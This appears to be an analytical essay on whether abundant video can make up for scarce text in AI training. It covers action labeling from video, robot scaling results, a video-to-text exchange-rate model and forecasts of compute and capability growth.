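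Levine observed that video models had not developed reasoning comparable to that of language models, even though video is plentiful and shows the world directly, so predicting the next frame should work at least as well as predicting the next word. He attributed the difference to the data, because text records the results of human thought. Someone who explains how to get through a maze may mention the dead ends and why they avoided them, while a video of a mouse in the maze shows only where the mouse went. On this view, a language model partly copies reasoning that people have already done, and a video model would have to develop its own.

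LeCun draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He considers scaling up language models a doomed approach, Quartz reports. Tong, LeCun and colleagues call text "a lossy compression of reality" and compare language models to the prisoners in Plato's cave, who see only the shadows of objects. Yang, Walker and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *Video as the New Language for Real-World Decision Making* that video contains physical information that is hard to put into words. A description of tying a shoelace, for example, leaves out most of what the fingers do.

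The experiments on language mostly support Levine. Adding video or pictures hardly changed how well models predicted ordinary text, and models learned most of their spatial reasoning without seeing any images. The chess result also fits his argument, because people have written down many games and explained many moves.

His observation about video models looks weaker than it did in June 2025. Veo 3 solved mazes that Veo 2 could not, and another video model learned routes from fewer examples than a language model of similar size. But Veo 3 and the second model also take instructions in text, so their results don't show what a model could learn from unlabeled video alone. They succeed mainly in tasks where the answer is visible on the screen, and none of these experiments shows a video model working through a legal argument or finding an error in a proof.

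If Levine is right, the most valuable videos should be those in which people explain their reasoning aloud, such as lectures and narrated repair demonstrations. NVIDIA's filters would probably remove much of this footage, and Tong and colleagues' model could not have learned from the narration because it did not process audio. A developer could test Levine's argument by training one model on 100,000 hours of narrated demonstrations and another on the same footage without sound.

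LeCun's argument is harder to judge from these studies, because a written test can measure only what people can put into words. Pictures gave no consistent advantage on written questions about physical common sense, such as which household object would work for a task, but perhaps only because people have already written down enough to answer them. The gains in following routes and planning moves suggest that text leaves something out, even for problems posed in words.

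The errors of video generators are weaker evidence against LeCun than they might seem, because they come from the kind of model he criticizes, one that tries to reproduce every visible detail. *A Survey: Learning Embodied Intelligence from Physical Simulators and World Models* (2025) describes his alternative, V-JEPA, which predicts an abstract description of the missing parts of a video. Such a model doesn't need to get every leaf right to predict that a branch will fall. If V-JEPA models also failed to learn physics from much more video, that would be stronger evidence against him.

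*World Models* treats it as an open question whether a model can learn how the world works from passively recorded video or needs to act and observe the results. A child holding a spoon can choose when to drop it and see what changes, whereas a model watching videos of falling spoons can't test what would have happened if someone had held on.

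## Learning to act from video without action labels

Video could add the most to text when a model has to act, because it shows movements that are hard to describe. But a video of someone opening a jar doesn't include the motor commands a robot would need to repeat the movement, and a screen recording shows a menu opening but not which key was pressed to open it.

The simplest way to train a policy, a model that chooses actions, is imitation. This requires a record of what a person saw at each moment (the observation) and what they did next (the action). Ordinary video supplies only the observations. For robots, developers usually get both through teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot remotely while a computer logs every command. Xiaomi, which develops robot models, describes this as slow, costly and tied to hardware. An operator with one robot produces at most one hour of data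 per hour, while people upload about 30,000 hours of video to YouTube in the same time.

### Labeling video with an inverse dynamics model

One remedy is to train a second model to work out the missing actions. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) did this at OpenAI with the video game Minecraft in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*. They paid contractors to play while software recorded every keypress and mouse movement. They then used these recordings to train an inverse dynamics model, which takes a stretch of video and outputs the action at each moment.

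Inferring past actions from video is easier than choosing actions because the model can also look at later frames. If a block of wood is cracked in one frame and gone a few frames later, the player was holding down the attack button. A policy has to predict the action before it happens, so it must also guess what the player wants. A player facing a tree might chop it down or walk around it.

The best inverse dynamics model, trained on 1,962 hours of recordings, identified 90.6% of keypresses correctly. It needed about a hundredth as much data as a policy trained directly on the same recordings. Even 100 hours were enough to train a fairly accurate inverse dynamics model.

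The team then found about 270,000 hours of Minecraft video on the web. They removed segments that had overlays, such as the player's face, or came from the wrong game mode, which left about 70,000 hours. The inverse dynamics model labeled the actions in this footage, and a policy with half a billion parameters learned to imitate them. Training took nine days on 720 V100 chips. If the chips ran at 40% of their top speed, that is about 3 × 10²² FLOP, or less than a ten-thousandth of Grok 4's compute.

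This policy could chop down trees and make simple items, but it was much worse than the contractors. It made 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, compared with their 5.44. It was most useful as a starting point for reinforcement learning. A policy that presses buttons at random almost never gets a first log, because that takes 60 attack actions in a row. With a 50% chance of attacking at each step, the probability is less than one in a quintillion. Starting from the video-trained policy, reinforcement learning produced an agent that could make diamond tools, a task that takes skilled players over 20 minutes and about 24,000 actions.

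The policy's loss on the contractors' recordings was a poor measure of its skill. This loss began to rise after the seventh of 30 passes over the video, but the policy's performance in the game didn't noticeably fall, and later passes still made it a better starting point for further training.

The same method suits computer use, because people also use a keyboard and mouse there. *VideoAgentTrek* (2025) extracted 1.52 million actions from 39,000 YouTube videos. Training on this data raised an agent's success rate on OSWorld-Verified, a set of desktop tasks, from 9.3% to 15.8%. Leading commercial agents now score several times as high, so the result shows only that the videos helped a weak agent. A single before-and-after comparison also can't show how much another 39,000 videos would add.

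On-screen actions are easy to label without human annotation, because a program that clicks on a page can record what it clicked. *Watch and Learn* (2025) trained its inverse dynamics model on over 600,000 automatically labeled steps from real websites.

Robots are harder, because a video of a human hand contains no robot commands to recover. People and robots also look and move differently, which Physical Intelligence calls a domain gap. One way around this is to generate a video of the robot doing the task and then derive the commands from that video. 1X's *From Video to Action* describes such a system for the company's humanoid, NEO. According to 1X, the system handles unfamiliar objects and tasks without pretraining on large amounts of robot data.

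### Inferring actions from changes between frames

A second remedy starts without real action labels. Google DeepMind's Genie, a 2024 world model trained on recordings of platform games, made this approach widely known. Genie learns latent actions, which are short codes for what changed between one frame and the next.

Two networks learn the codes together. The first takes both frames and outputs a code. The second is given only the earlier frame and the code, and reproduces the later frame. The code is far too small to hold a picture, so it is most useful when it carries what the second network can't predict from the earlier frame. In a platform game, the second network can predict the scenery and the effect of gravity, but not the player's next button press. If the networks can use only eight codes, one may represent jumping and another moving left. The developer then needs only enough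 labeled data to match the codes to real commands.

A latent action can represent any unpredictable change, including camera shake or a person walking past. Such changes are rare in platform games, but they happen constantly in footage from a head-mounted camera.

*DreamDojo* (2026) applied the idea to 44,000 hours of such first-person footage, using latent actions that vary continuously. Unlike a short list of codes, a continuous code can distinguish a slight turn of the wrist from a large one. *ViPRA* (Routray, Pan and colleagues, 2025) learned latent actions from videos of both people and robots before fine-tuning the model for robot control. *Native Action-Prior Learning from Videos for World Action Models* (2026) drops the separate latent-action model. It first trains the part of the network that will later control the robot to help predict future frames, then trains on demonstrations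 with recorded actions.

None of these methods removes the need for robot data. *JoyAI-RA 0.5* (2026), a robot model from the Chinese retailer JD, learns partly through latent actions. topicqueue reports in *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* that JD used over 53,000 hours of human video and still added more than 8,000 hours of robot demonstrations.

### Adapting a video predictor

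A developer can also leave actions out of pretraining and add them afterward. After pretraining V-JEPA 2 on over a million hours of video, Meta trained a second predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings from a robot arm, including the arm's movements. This predictor estimates what a scene will be like after a proposed movement.

To have the arm move a cup, the user supplies a picture of the cup in its new place. The program tries many sequences of movements in the predictor and picks the one whose predicted outcome is closest to the picture. The arm makes the first movement, the camera records the result, and the program plans again.

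Tong and colleagues tested how much plain video contributes to this kind of planning. Their model predicted the next view from a moving robot's camera, given four frames and a movement written as ordinary text. For each test, a program sampled 120 eight-step sequences of movements and looked for one that would end at a goal image. The team then measured how far the planned path strayed from the one the robot had taken.

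A model trained on 50 billion tokens of navigation data and 50 billion of plain video planned better than one trained on 100 billion tokens of navigation data. Captioned images and text also helped, but less than video. A second experiment fixed the total at 200 billion tokens and varied the share of navigation data. Performance was competitive at 1%, and larger shares barely improved it.

One percent of 200 billion is still 2 billion tokens, or about 1.5 million examples of five frames each. Navigation is also an easy case, since a few numbers describe each movement, whereas a robot hand may have more than 20 joints. The team compared planned paths with recordings, so the model's mistakes never affected a robot's movements.

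Planning scores can also depend heavily on the test settings. topicqueue describes an independent check of LeWorldModel, a world model from a team that includes LeCun. The LeWorldModel paper and its published code specify different settings, and the same trained model scored 14% under one and 84% under the other.

### Scaling with first-person video

The clearest measurements of scaling for robots come from first-person video of people using their hands. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy at NVIDIA on 20,854 hours of this video. Software estimated wrist and finger positions in each frame, and the team converted them into joint angles for a 22-joint robot hand. The resulting action labels are noisy, but they required no manual annotation.

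The team then trained the policy on 344 tabletop tasks that both people and a robot had performed in matching scenes. This stage used about 50 hours of human data and 4 hours of robot data. Finally, they fine-tuned the policy on up to 100 robot demonstrations of each test task, such as unscrewing a bottle cap or drawing up liquid with a syringe.

The scaling experiments omitted the middle stage and varied the amount of human video from 1,000 to 20,000 hours. The loss in predicting human hand movements followed a logarithmic law almost exactly (R² = 0.998), though the fit used only five points. The robot's average task completion, which gives credit for partial success, was 0.30 at 1,000 hours and rose with every increase in video.

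*HumanScale* (2026) found a similar pattern between 100 and 5,000 hours. It measured how well a model predicted robot actions after fine-tuning on robot data and fitted

L = a − b ln(D)

Here D is the number of hours of human video, and a and b are fitted constants. Each doubling of D lowers the loss by the same amount, b × ln 2. Going from 10,000 to 20,000 hours therefore lowers the loss only as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. The fit was better for unseen tasks (R² = 0.94) than for seen ones (0.86). The law can't hold indefinitely, because the loss would eventually become negative.

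Hours of video may not be the best measure of the data. *HumanScale* attributes its steady gains to the variety of objects, skills and places in the footage, and *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) also found that greater variety improves results.

General video seems to be a poor substitute, at least for delicate work. *Motus2* (2026) compared three starting points for a robot, each given the same fine-tuning, on five tasks that included screwing in a light bulb.

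| Starting point | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| General video generator | 0% |
| After pretraining on first-person human video | 51% |
| After further training on robot data | 84% |

Each task had 20 trials. Arkhangelskiy (2026) notes in *PhAIL* that most tests of robot policies use 25 trials or fewer per condition and almost never report confidence intervals. With 20 trials, a measured success rate of 60% is compatible with a true rate from about 39% to 78%. The differences between the averages in *Motus2* are too large to be chance, but the results for individual tasks are imprecise.

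*SWAM* (2026) also reports no successes on real robots without video pretraining, and tests models pretrained on roughly 22,500 to 90,000 hours of video. The models that saw more video also trained for more steps, so the comparison can't separate the effect of more video from that of more compute.

### Company results: DYNA-2 and Praxis-1

In the largest experiment, Dyna Robotics trained its DYNA-2 model on up to a million hours of first-person video. According to topicqueue, the model's average success rate on 14 tasks, measured after further training on robot data, rose as follows.

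| Hours of human video | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 28% |
| 100,000 | 45% |
| 1 million | 53% |

Dyna Robotics (2026) claims that performance improves smoothly with every added hour and does not level off. The table supports the claim of steady improvement, but the last tenfold increase in hours added 8 percentage points, compared with 17 for the one before. One task, turning a key in a lockbox, went from 0% at 100,000 hours to 90% at a million. If it is one of the 14 tasks and all count equally, it accounts for more than 6 of those 8 points.

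According to gmagazine, the company's fitted curve shows the error on unseen human video falling as about D^−0.018. A thousandfold increase in video would reduce the error by only about 12%, while the success rate more than doubled. Small improvements at each step can have a large effect on success because they compound over a long task. A task with 20 steps succeeds 19% of the time if each step works 92% of the time, and 54% of the time if each step works 97% of the time.

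Dyna ran and scored its own tests and has released neither the model nor the data, so nobody outside the company has confirmed these results. The training video came with actions estimated from hand tracking, though the company says it trained on video alone. Twenty-seven of the 39 tasks used to test the model before adding robot data come from a public dataset, so other teams could try to replicate some of the results.

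Runway, which makes video generators, released the weights of its robot model Praxis-1 in September 2026. Praxis-1 is a world-action model, which NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* defines as a policy built on a pretrained world model or video model. Runway says that learning from large-scale video gives Praxis-1 a head start on any new robot. Its reasoning is that robot data is limited but video is practically infinite, according to *Runway*, an essay that co-CEO Germanidis co-wrote for a newsletter the company sponsors.

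On NVIDIA's RoboLab leaderboard, Praxis-1 completed 555 of 1,200 trials, or 46.2%. This was the highest score among models listed as world-action models, and the next best reached 42.9%. But the top two entries overall, at 86.0% and 57.1%, were agents built on language models, and a policy built on a vision-language model reached 49.2%. The leaderboard doesn't list who ran the trials, and the entries differ in size, training data and sensors, so the ranking can't show how much learning from video helped Praxis-1.

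Success in such tests may not carry over to ordinary workplaces. Rivière and Denain warn in *Where Autonomy Works* (2026) that a robot may do a task well in a demonstration and still be unreliable in deployment.

### Video, labels or compute

The amount of data with recorded actions varies widely between systems.

| System | Video without recorded actions (hours) | Data with recorded actions (hours) |
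|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues, Minecraft | 70,000 | 1,962 |
| *JoyAI-RA 0.5* | Over 53,000 | Over 8,000 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Over 1 million | Under 62 |
| Zheng and colleagues | 20,854 | About 54, plus demonstrations of each task |

Action labels are no longer in seriously short supply for games and computer use, because a small labeled set makes a large collection of unlabeled recordings usable. Robots still have the fewest hours of labeled action, though some systems need surprisingly little. V-JEPA 2 needed only 62 hours for simple tasks such as picking up an object and putting it down, but this is little evidence of how much a robot would need for a harder task such as using a syringe.

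Suitable video is also scarcer than the total for YouTube suggests. At one frame, or 256 tokens, a second, Dyna's million hours of video come to 0.92 trillion tokens. By the text rule, that is enough for a compute-optimal run of 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1/2,000 of Grok 4's compute. One frame a second is probably too coarse for learning control, since the Minecraft policy acted 20 times a second. At 20 frames a second, the same footage comes to 18 trillion tokens, enough for 10²⁶ FLOP, or a fifth of Grok 4's compute. A developer with as much compute as Grok 4 used would be limited by data at either rate, but smaller companies could run short of compute at the higher one.

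If general video could teach the same skills, YouTube would supply the missing data, and compute would again be the limit for a developer with access to YouTube. The navigation results of Tong and colleagues suggest that it can, but the 0% in *Motus2* is evidence against this. A team could settle this by pretraining one model on a million hours of general video and another on 100,000 hours of first-person video, then fine-tuning both on the same robot data.

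Developers can also pay for more first-person footage. A run with Grok 4's compute would need 2.2 million hours of it at 20 frames a second, or 44 million hours at one frame a second. Paying people an extra $10 an hour to wear cameras at work would cost between $22 million and $440 million, compared with about $350 million for the chips. Xiaomi avoids the labeling problem by collecting over 100,000 hours of data with handheld grippers that record a person's movements as they work.

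Robots also produce labeled data whenever they act, since the computer logs the commands it sends. The developer then needs to know which attempts went well. RynnValue, a model that topicqueue describes, was trained to judge this on over 7,000 hours of recordings by predicting the time left to complete the task. Its developers report that it raised a real robot's success rate from 52.5% to 72.5%.

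Some robot data will probably remain necessary no matter how much video developers collect, because hand tracking estimates where the fingers are but not how hard they press. A robot that turns a light bulb with the right motion but the wrong force will drop or break it.

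## What abundant video implies for the speed of progress

Video helps models plan routes and control robots, but it barely changes how well they predict text. So whether abundant video speeds up general AI progress depends on how much text it can replace. A simple formula shows how large the effect could be.

### An exchange rate between video and text

Let t be the number of fresh text tokens that one video token is worth for a given skill. A developer with T text tokens and V video tokens then has

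effective data = T + t × V

At t = 0.1, a model learns as much from ten video tokens as from one text token. The table assumes 300 trillion text tokens, the effective stock that Villalobos and colleagues estimated. It also assumes 1,000 trillion usable video tokens, about what Google would have if it kept a fifth of YouTube and got the full benefit of repetition. The table uses the exponent of 0.28 that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted for the data penalty, the part of the error due to limited data.

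| t | Effective data (trillion tokens) | Change in data penalty | Growth in data needs that the video covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 200 | +12% | Minus 6 months |
| 0.01 | 310 | −1% | 2 weeks |
| 0.1 | 400 | −8% | 4 months |
| 1 | 1,300 | −34% | 22 months |

The last column shows how long each increase in data would keep up with growth in training compute. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the compute-optimal amount of data grows 2.24-fold a year, so a third more data covers about four months of that growth.

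In every row, a model of a given size takes 4.3 times as much compute to train as it would on the text alone, because it processes 1,300 trillion tokens instead of 300 trillion. Training a model with 15 trillion parameters, the optimal size for the text, would take 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. On the current trend, the largest runs would reach that level around the end of 2028.

Video looks more valuable if repeated text is excluded, which leaves only 100 trillion distinct text tokens. A t of 0.1 then doubles the effective data, reduces the data penalty by 18% and covers ten months of growth, but compute rises elevenfold. The value of t hardly matters for the rival without access to YouTube, whose 6.5 trillion usable video tokens would reduce its data penalty by only 0.6% even at t = 1.

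### What t might be

Nobody has measured t, so all these values are assumptions. For general language skills, the available guesses are around 0.1 or lower. The estimate by Villalobos and colleagues implies that t is about 0.04 to 0.12 at 256 video tokens a second, or below 0.02 if only the speech is useful. The experiment by Tong and colleagues could not distinguish any of these values from zero.

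The rate, t, can also be negative. Khandelwal and colleagues' formula implies that t for captioned images is about −0.5 when a developer adds one image token for every ten text tokens, and about −0.24 when the amounts are equal. So t probably changes with the mixture, and a single value is at best an average.

For other skills, t may be above 1. Tong and colleagues found that their model planned routes better when they replaced half of its navigation data with plain video. For that skill, a video token was worth more than another token of navigation data, though the experiment didn't measure how many text tokens a video token was worth.

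Better video tokenizers could also greatly reduce the compute needed to substitute video for text. Epoch AI assumed that a second of video could eventually take up 22 tokens, each worth as much as a text token. The video in the table would then shrink from 1,000 trillion tokens to 86 trillion. It would reduce the data penalty by 7%, almost as much as at t = 0.1, but add only 29% to the compute.

If most of the value for language is in the speech, models could train on transcripts instead, which takes even less compute. A transcript has about 3.3 tokens per second of speech, so training on it takes roughly an eightieth of the compute needed for the same footage at 256 tokens per second. All of YouTube would yield at most 32 trillion transcript tokens. Adding them to 300 trillion text tokens would reduce the data penalty by about 3% and increase compute by 11%.

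A developer with 4.3 times the compute could instead ignore the video and train a model 4.3 times as large on the same text. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted an exponent of 0.34 for model size, so the larger model's size penalty would be 39% lower. If the original model was the optimal size, this would reduce the total error by as much as cutting the data penalty by 32%. So even at t = 1, video is only about as useful as a larger model, and at t = 0.1 it is far less useful.

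That comparison changes as the model grows, because each further enlargement helps less. By the same formula, video at t = 0.1 becomes the better use of a 4.3-fold increase in compute only once the model is nearly 70 times larger than optimal. The real crossover probably comes earlier, because two thirds of the 300 trillion text tokens are repeats and the formula does not account for overfitting.

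### Three scenarios

**Video replaces missing text.** In the most favorable scenario, video makes up for the shortage of text, and general progress continues at its present pace. This would require a t close to 1 for reading, writing and reasoning. Experiments that added pictures or video to text are mostly evidence against this, apart from modest gains in spatial reasoning. Narrated footage might do better. Epoch AI cites work in which training on speech and text together gave better results than training on either alone, and the benefit seemed to grow with scale, but says there is too little research on such transfer to draw a firm conclusion.

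Video mainly adds coverage (examples of skills missing from the existing data), so some of it could speed up general progress without replacing much text. *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, distinguishes a lack of coverage from a lack of quantity (more of the same data) or quality (better demonstrations of the same skills).

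One gap in the available data is AI research itself. Forethought observes that code is abundant but little data shows good research taste, such as how a researcher decides which experiment to run. It suggests developers might have to record people's screens as they work. If a few thousand hours of such recordings helped models do research that improves later models, they could matter more to the speed of progress than a billion hours of ordinary video.

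**Video speeds up perception, prediction and control only.** In this scenario, models get better at seeing, anticipating events and moving, while progress in language, mathematics and programming depends on text, compute and reinforcement learning. Most of the evidence fits this scenario, including the gains in navigation and robotics. Tong and colleagues also trained a model on movements written as numbers, then gave it requests in ordinary English, such as "get out of the shadow!" It generated the views a camera would capture while following the request. They show selected examples rather than a success rate, so it is unclear how reliably this works.

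Learning to predict images may also help a model understand them. Tong and colleagues examined a mixture-of-experts model and found that it used largely the same experts to generate images as to interpret them (the correlation was at least 0.90 in every layer they compared).

Progress in these areas could be fast for a while, because the largest known video runs used only about a fiftieth of Grok 4's compute. A company that moved a frontier-sized compute budget to video would immediately get an increase that would otherwise take about 2.4 years if compute grew fivefold a year. It could do this only once, and training robots would still require suitable footage and some recorded actions.

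**Video uses compute that would have produced more progress elsewhere.** A company might train on video because it expects world models to succeed or wants to sell a video generator, and its language models would improve more slowly as a result. In the experiments of Wu and colleagues, each unit of compute spent on illustrated documents reduced the compute needed for text by only 0.37 to 0.5 units. Synthetic text might also be a better use of compute. In a speculative calculation, Epoch AI estimated that generating high-quality training text would take about as much compute as training on it. That would double the compute for a run, compared with the 4.3-fold increase for the video in the table.

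Some of the harm to language is avoidable. Tong and colleagues kept 16 experts active per token but increased the number available from 32 to 1,008, and predictions of both text and images improved without extra compute per token. Adding experts can therefore reduce the competition for capacity, but the compute used on video is still unavailable for language. Developers who track their models' scores would presumably notice if video weren't worth the compute, so this scenario seems more likely to waste one or two of a company's training runs than to slow the whole field for years.

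### What forecasters expect

Epoch AI treats multimodal data as one of several moderate additions to the supply of training data. In 2024 it expected images and video each to contribute about as much as text. It noted that images then made up 10% to 40% of the training data of multimodal models, and that this share would have to far exceed text's share to expand the supply much. Villalobos and colleagues listed multimodal data alongside synthetic data and more data-efficient training, and expected investment in these methods to succeed.

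Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* estimates that developers could exhaust public text before 2027 but are unlikely to run out of training data altogether. Epoch AI expects synthetic data, especially for reasoning, and multimodal data to fill the gap. On this view, a text shortage changes what developers train on more than how fast models improve. The forecast doesn't depend on a high value of t for video, because synthetic data could fill most of the gap.

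Other forecasters expect progress to slow after about 2028, because compute growth will slow and text will run short at nearly the same time. The largest training system cost roughly $4–5 billion in 2024 and $22–28 billion in 2026. At that rate, the largest system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030, which no company could afford unless AI had become far more profitable. Once spending stops growing, compute can grow only as fast as chips get cheaper, or about 1.4-fold a year. The largest systems would become about 2,000 times as powerful between 2022 and 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take more than 20 years.

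If a very sparse mixture-of-experts model needs 240 tokens per active parameter, a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028 or 2029 would need 1,400 trillion tokens. Text can't supply that many, even with several passes. Adding the 1,000 trillion video tokens would nearly meet the need at t = 1, but at t = 0.1 the effective total would be only 400 trillion.

A slowdown in compute would make the data last longer. If compute grew only 1.4-fold a year, data needs would grow about 18% a year, and video at t = 0.1 would cover 20 months of growth instead of four. The effects of the two shortages therefore can't simply be added together. Proponents concede that cheaper chips, rising investment or more data-efficient training could reduce the slowdown. If compute grew 1.55-fold a year, the second 2,000-fold increase would take about 17 years.

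There is no sign yet that compute spending is leveling off. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that it was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, a rate of close to $40 billion a year, though part of that pays for serving customers. Two more years of fourfold growth would bring Anthropic's annual spending to about $640 billion. The faster spending grows now, the sooner it reaches a level that companies can't sustain without much higher revenue.

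Supporters of world models expect video to contribute more. Tong, LeCun and colleagues describe high-quality text as nearly exhausted and the visual world as an endless source of data. They conclude that models must learn directly from the visual world, but don't say when such models would overtake language models.

Their case partly depends on t rising as training methods improve. LeCun has argued that prediction works well for text because a model can assign a probability to every possible next token, but that it can't do this for video because there are infinitely many possible next frames. If the difficulty lies in the training method, a model that predicts an abstract description of the next frame could learn far more from the same footage. In that case, experiments with current methods underestimate the value of video.

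Forethought questions how much the stock of data will matter in the long run. It expects that AI systems doing AI research will find learning methods that need no more examples than a person does. A shortage of data would slow the early stages of this research but not stop it. The argument depends on automated research succeeding, and Forethought considers it plausible that data shortages will delay that success too.

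### The record of 2025 and 2026

Benchmark scores do not suggest that scarce text is already slowing general progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best models gained about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterward.

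Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had gained 14 points a year since September 2024. The best models without such reasoning had gained 6 points a year. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 166 according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, within a point of the trend line for that month.

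The index therefore shows no slowdown, but it is a weak test of whether the text shortage slows progress. Projections based on compute imply that a frontier run would not have needed all the distinct text until around August 2026, so nearly all these models predate the point when the shortage should start to affect progress. The index also cannot yet test the prediction of a slowdown after 2028.

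The evidence for a speedup is also narrow. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated* (2026) found one in three of four measures, but all three focus on programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. The fourth, an index based on WeirdML V2, rose at a constant rate. In that test, models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI cautions that it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to rule out a speedup.

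### How much came from reinforcement learning

Forethought argues that a shortage of high-quality web text slowed progress in 2025, compared with a world that had more of it, but that reinforcement learning and other new techniques compensated for the shortage. Nobody can observe that world, but the index allows a rough estimate.

If models without reasoning had kept gaining 6 points a year, the best of them would have scored about 145 in September 2026, some 20 points below Astra. Reasoning models started nearly 5 points above the older trend and then gained about 8 points a year more than that trend. By this estimate, the shift to reasoning accounts for somewhat more than half of the recent gain of 14 points a year. The share is larger if a shortage of new text would have slowed the older trend.

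Pairs of models built on the same pretraining run give a more direct comparison. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to turn its V3 model into R1, which scored 139.7 in January 2025, compared with 133.1 for V3 a month earlier. In July 2025, the version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B trained to reason scored 144.8, compared with 139.0 for the version without extended reasoning. In each case, reasoning training added about 6 points without a new pretraining run, as much as scores rose in a year under the older trend.

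Larger training runs and larger datasets did not reliably produce better models. GPT-5 scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5, released five months earlier. Yet Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won’t* estimates that GPT-5 had a smaller final training run, because OpenAI concentrated on post-training, which includes reinforcement learning. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone*, but reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals. Its score was about 2 points below the trend for its release date. Some observers blame weaker training methods, so Grok 4's results don't show that the extra data was useless.

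None of these comparisons isolates the effect of reinforcement learning, because around the same time developers also began letting models use far more compute to answer each question. Epoch AI says the changes came too close together to separate cleanly.

Reinforcement learning may not be able to sustain progress for much longer. OpenAI's chart for o1, its first full reasoning model, shows accuracy rising from about 33% to 66% as compute for reinforcement learning increased a hundredfold. Such increases are possible only while reinforcement learning uses a small share of total training compute. *AI in 2030* cites reports that post-training could soon use as much compute as pretraining. After that, compute for reinforcement learning could grow only as fast as total training compute.

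Reinforcement learning might also mostly bring out abilities a model already has. Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained this way solved more problems than their base models when each had only a few attempts, but that the base models overtook them after 8 to 400 attempts, depending on the test. If that holds for much longer training, further progress will need better pretraining, and the value of t will matter much more than it has so far. The index has risen by more than 20 points since early 2025, but developers also introduced new base models in that time, so the increase doesn't show whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities or mostly brings out existing ones.

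### Measurements that would change the forecast

The first and fifth rows of the table concern the value of video, and the others concern the speed of general progress.

| Measurement | Reason to expect more or faster progress | Reason to expect less or slower progress |
|---|---|---|
| Error on text after adding narrated video to a fixed amount of text | Falls at least as much as with a tenth as many fresh text tokens (t of 0.1 or more) | Stays the same or rises |
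| Highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index on January 1, 2027 | Above 176 | Still 166 |
| Tests that developers have not targeted, such as WeirdML V2 | Scores start to rise faster | Scores keep rising at the old rate or slow down |
| Gain from reasoning training on an unchanged base model | Stays near 6 points or grows | Shrinks |
| Robot success after pretraining on general video | Approaches the results with first-person video | Stays near zero on delicate tasks |
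| Growth in developers' compute spending | Stays at threefold to fourfold a year | Drops sharply |

Epoch AI's trend gives a score of 170 for January 2027, with a 90% interval from 166 to 176. Astra already scores 166, so the low end would mean that no model had beaten it in four months. One such gap would be weak evidence, since new records come at irregular intervals.

Forecasters should also watch what developers pay for. Villalobos and colleagues noted in 2024 that laboratories spent far more on compute than on data, and expected the balance to reverse if data became the bottleneck. Rising payments for narrated or first-person footage would suggest that developers had found it useful in private experiments. A larger share of video in training would be harder to interpret, because developers might add it only because they lacked text.

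The narrated-video experiment would be cheap. Training a model with 10 billion active parameters on 520 billion tokens of text and 520 billion tokens of narrated video would take about 6 × 10²² FLOP, which would cost roughly $43,000 at $1 per H100-hour. A text-only model for comparison would cost half as much. But at t = 0.1, the video would reduce the data penalty by only about 3%, so the team would have to repeat both runs several times to distinguish the effect from chance.
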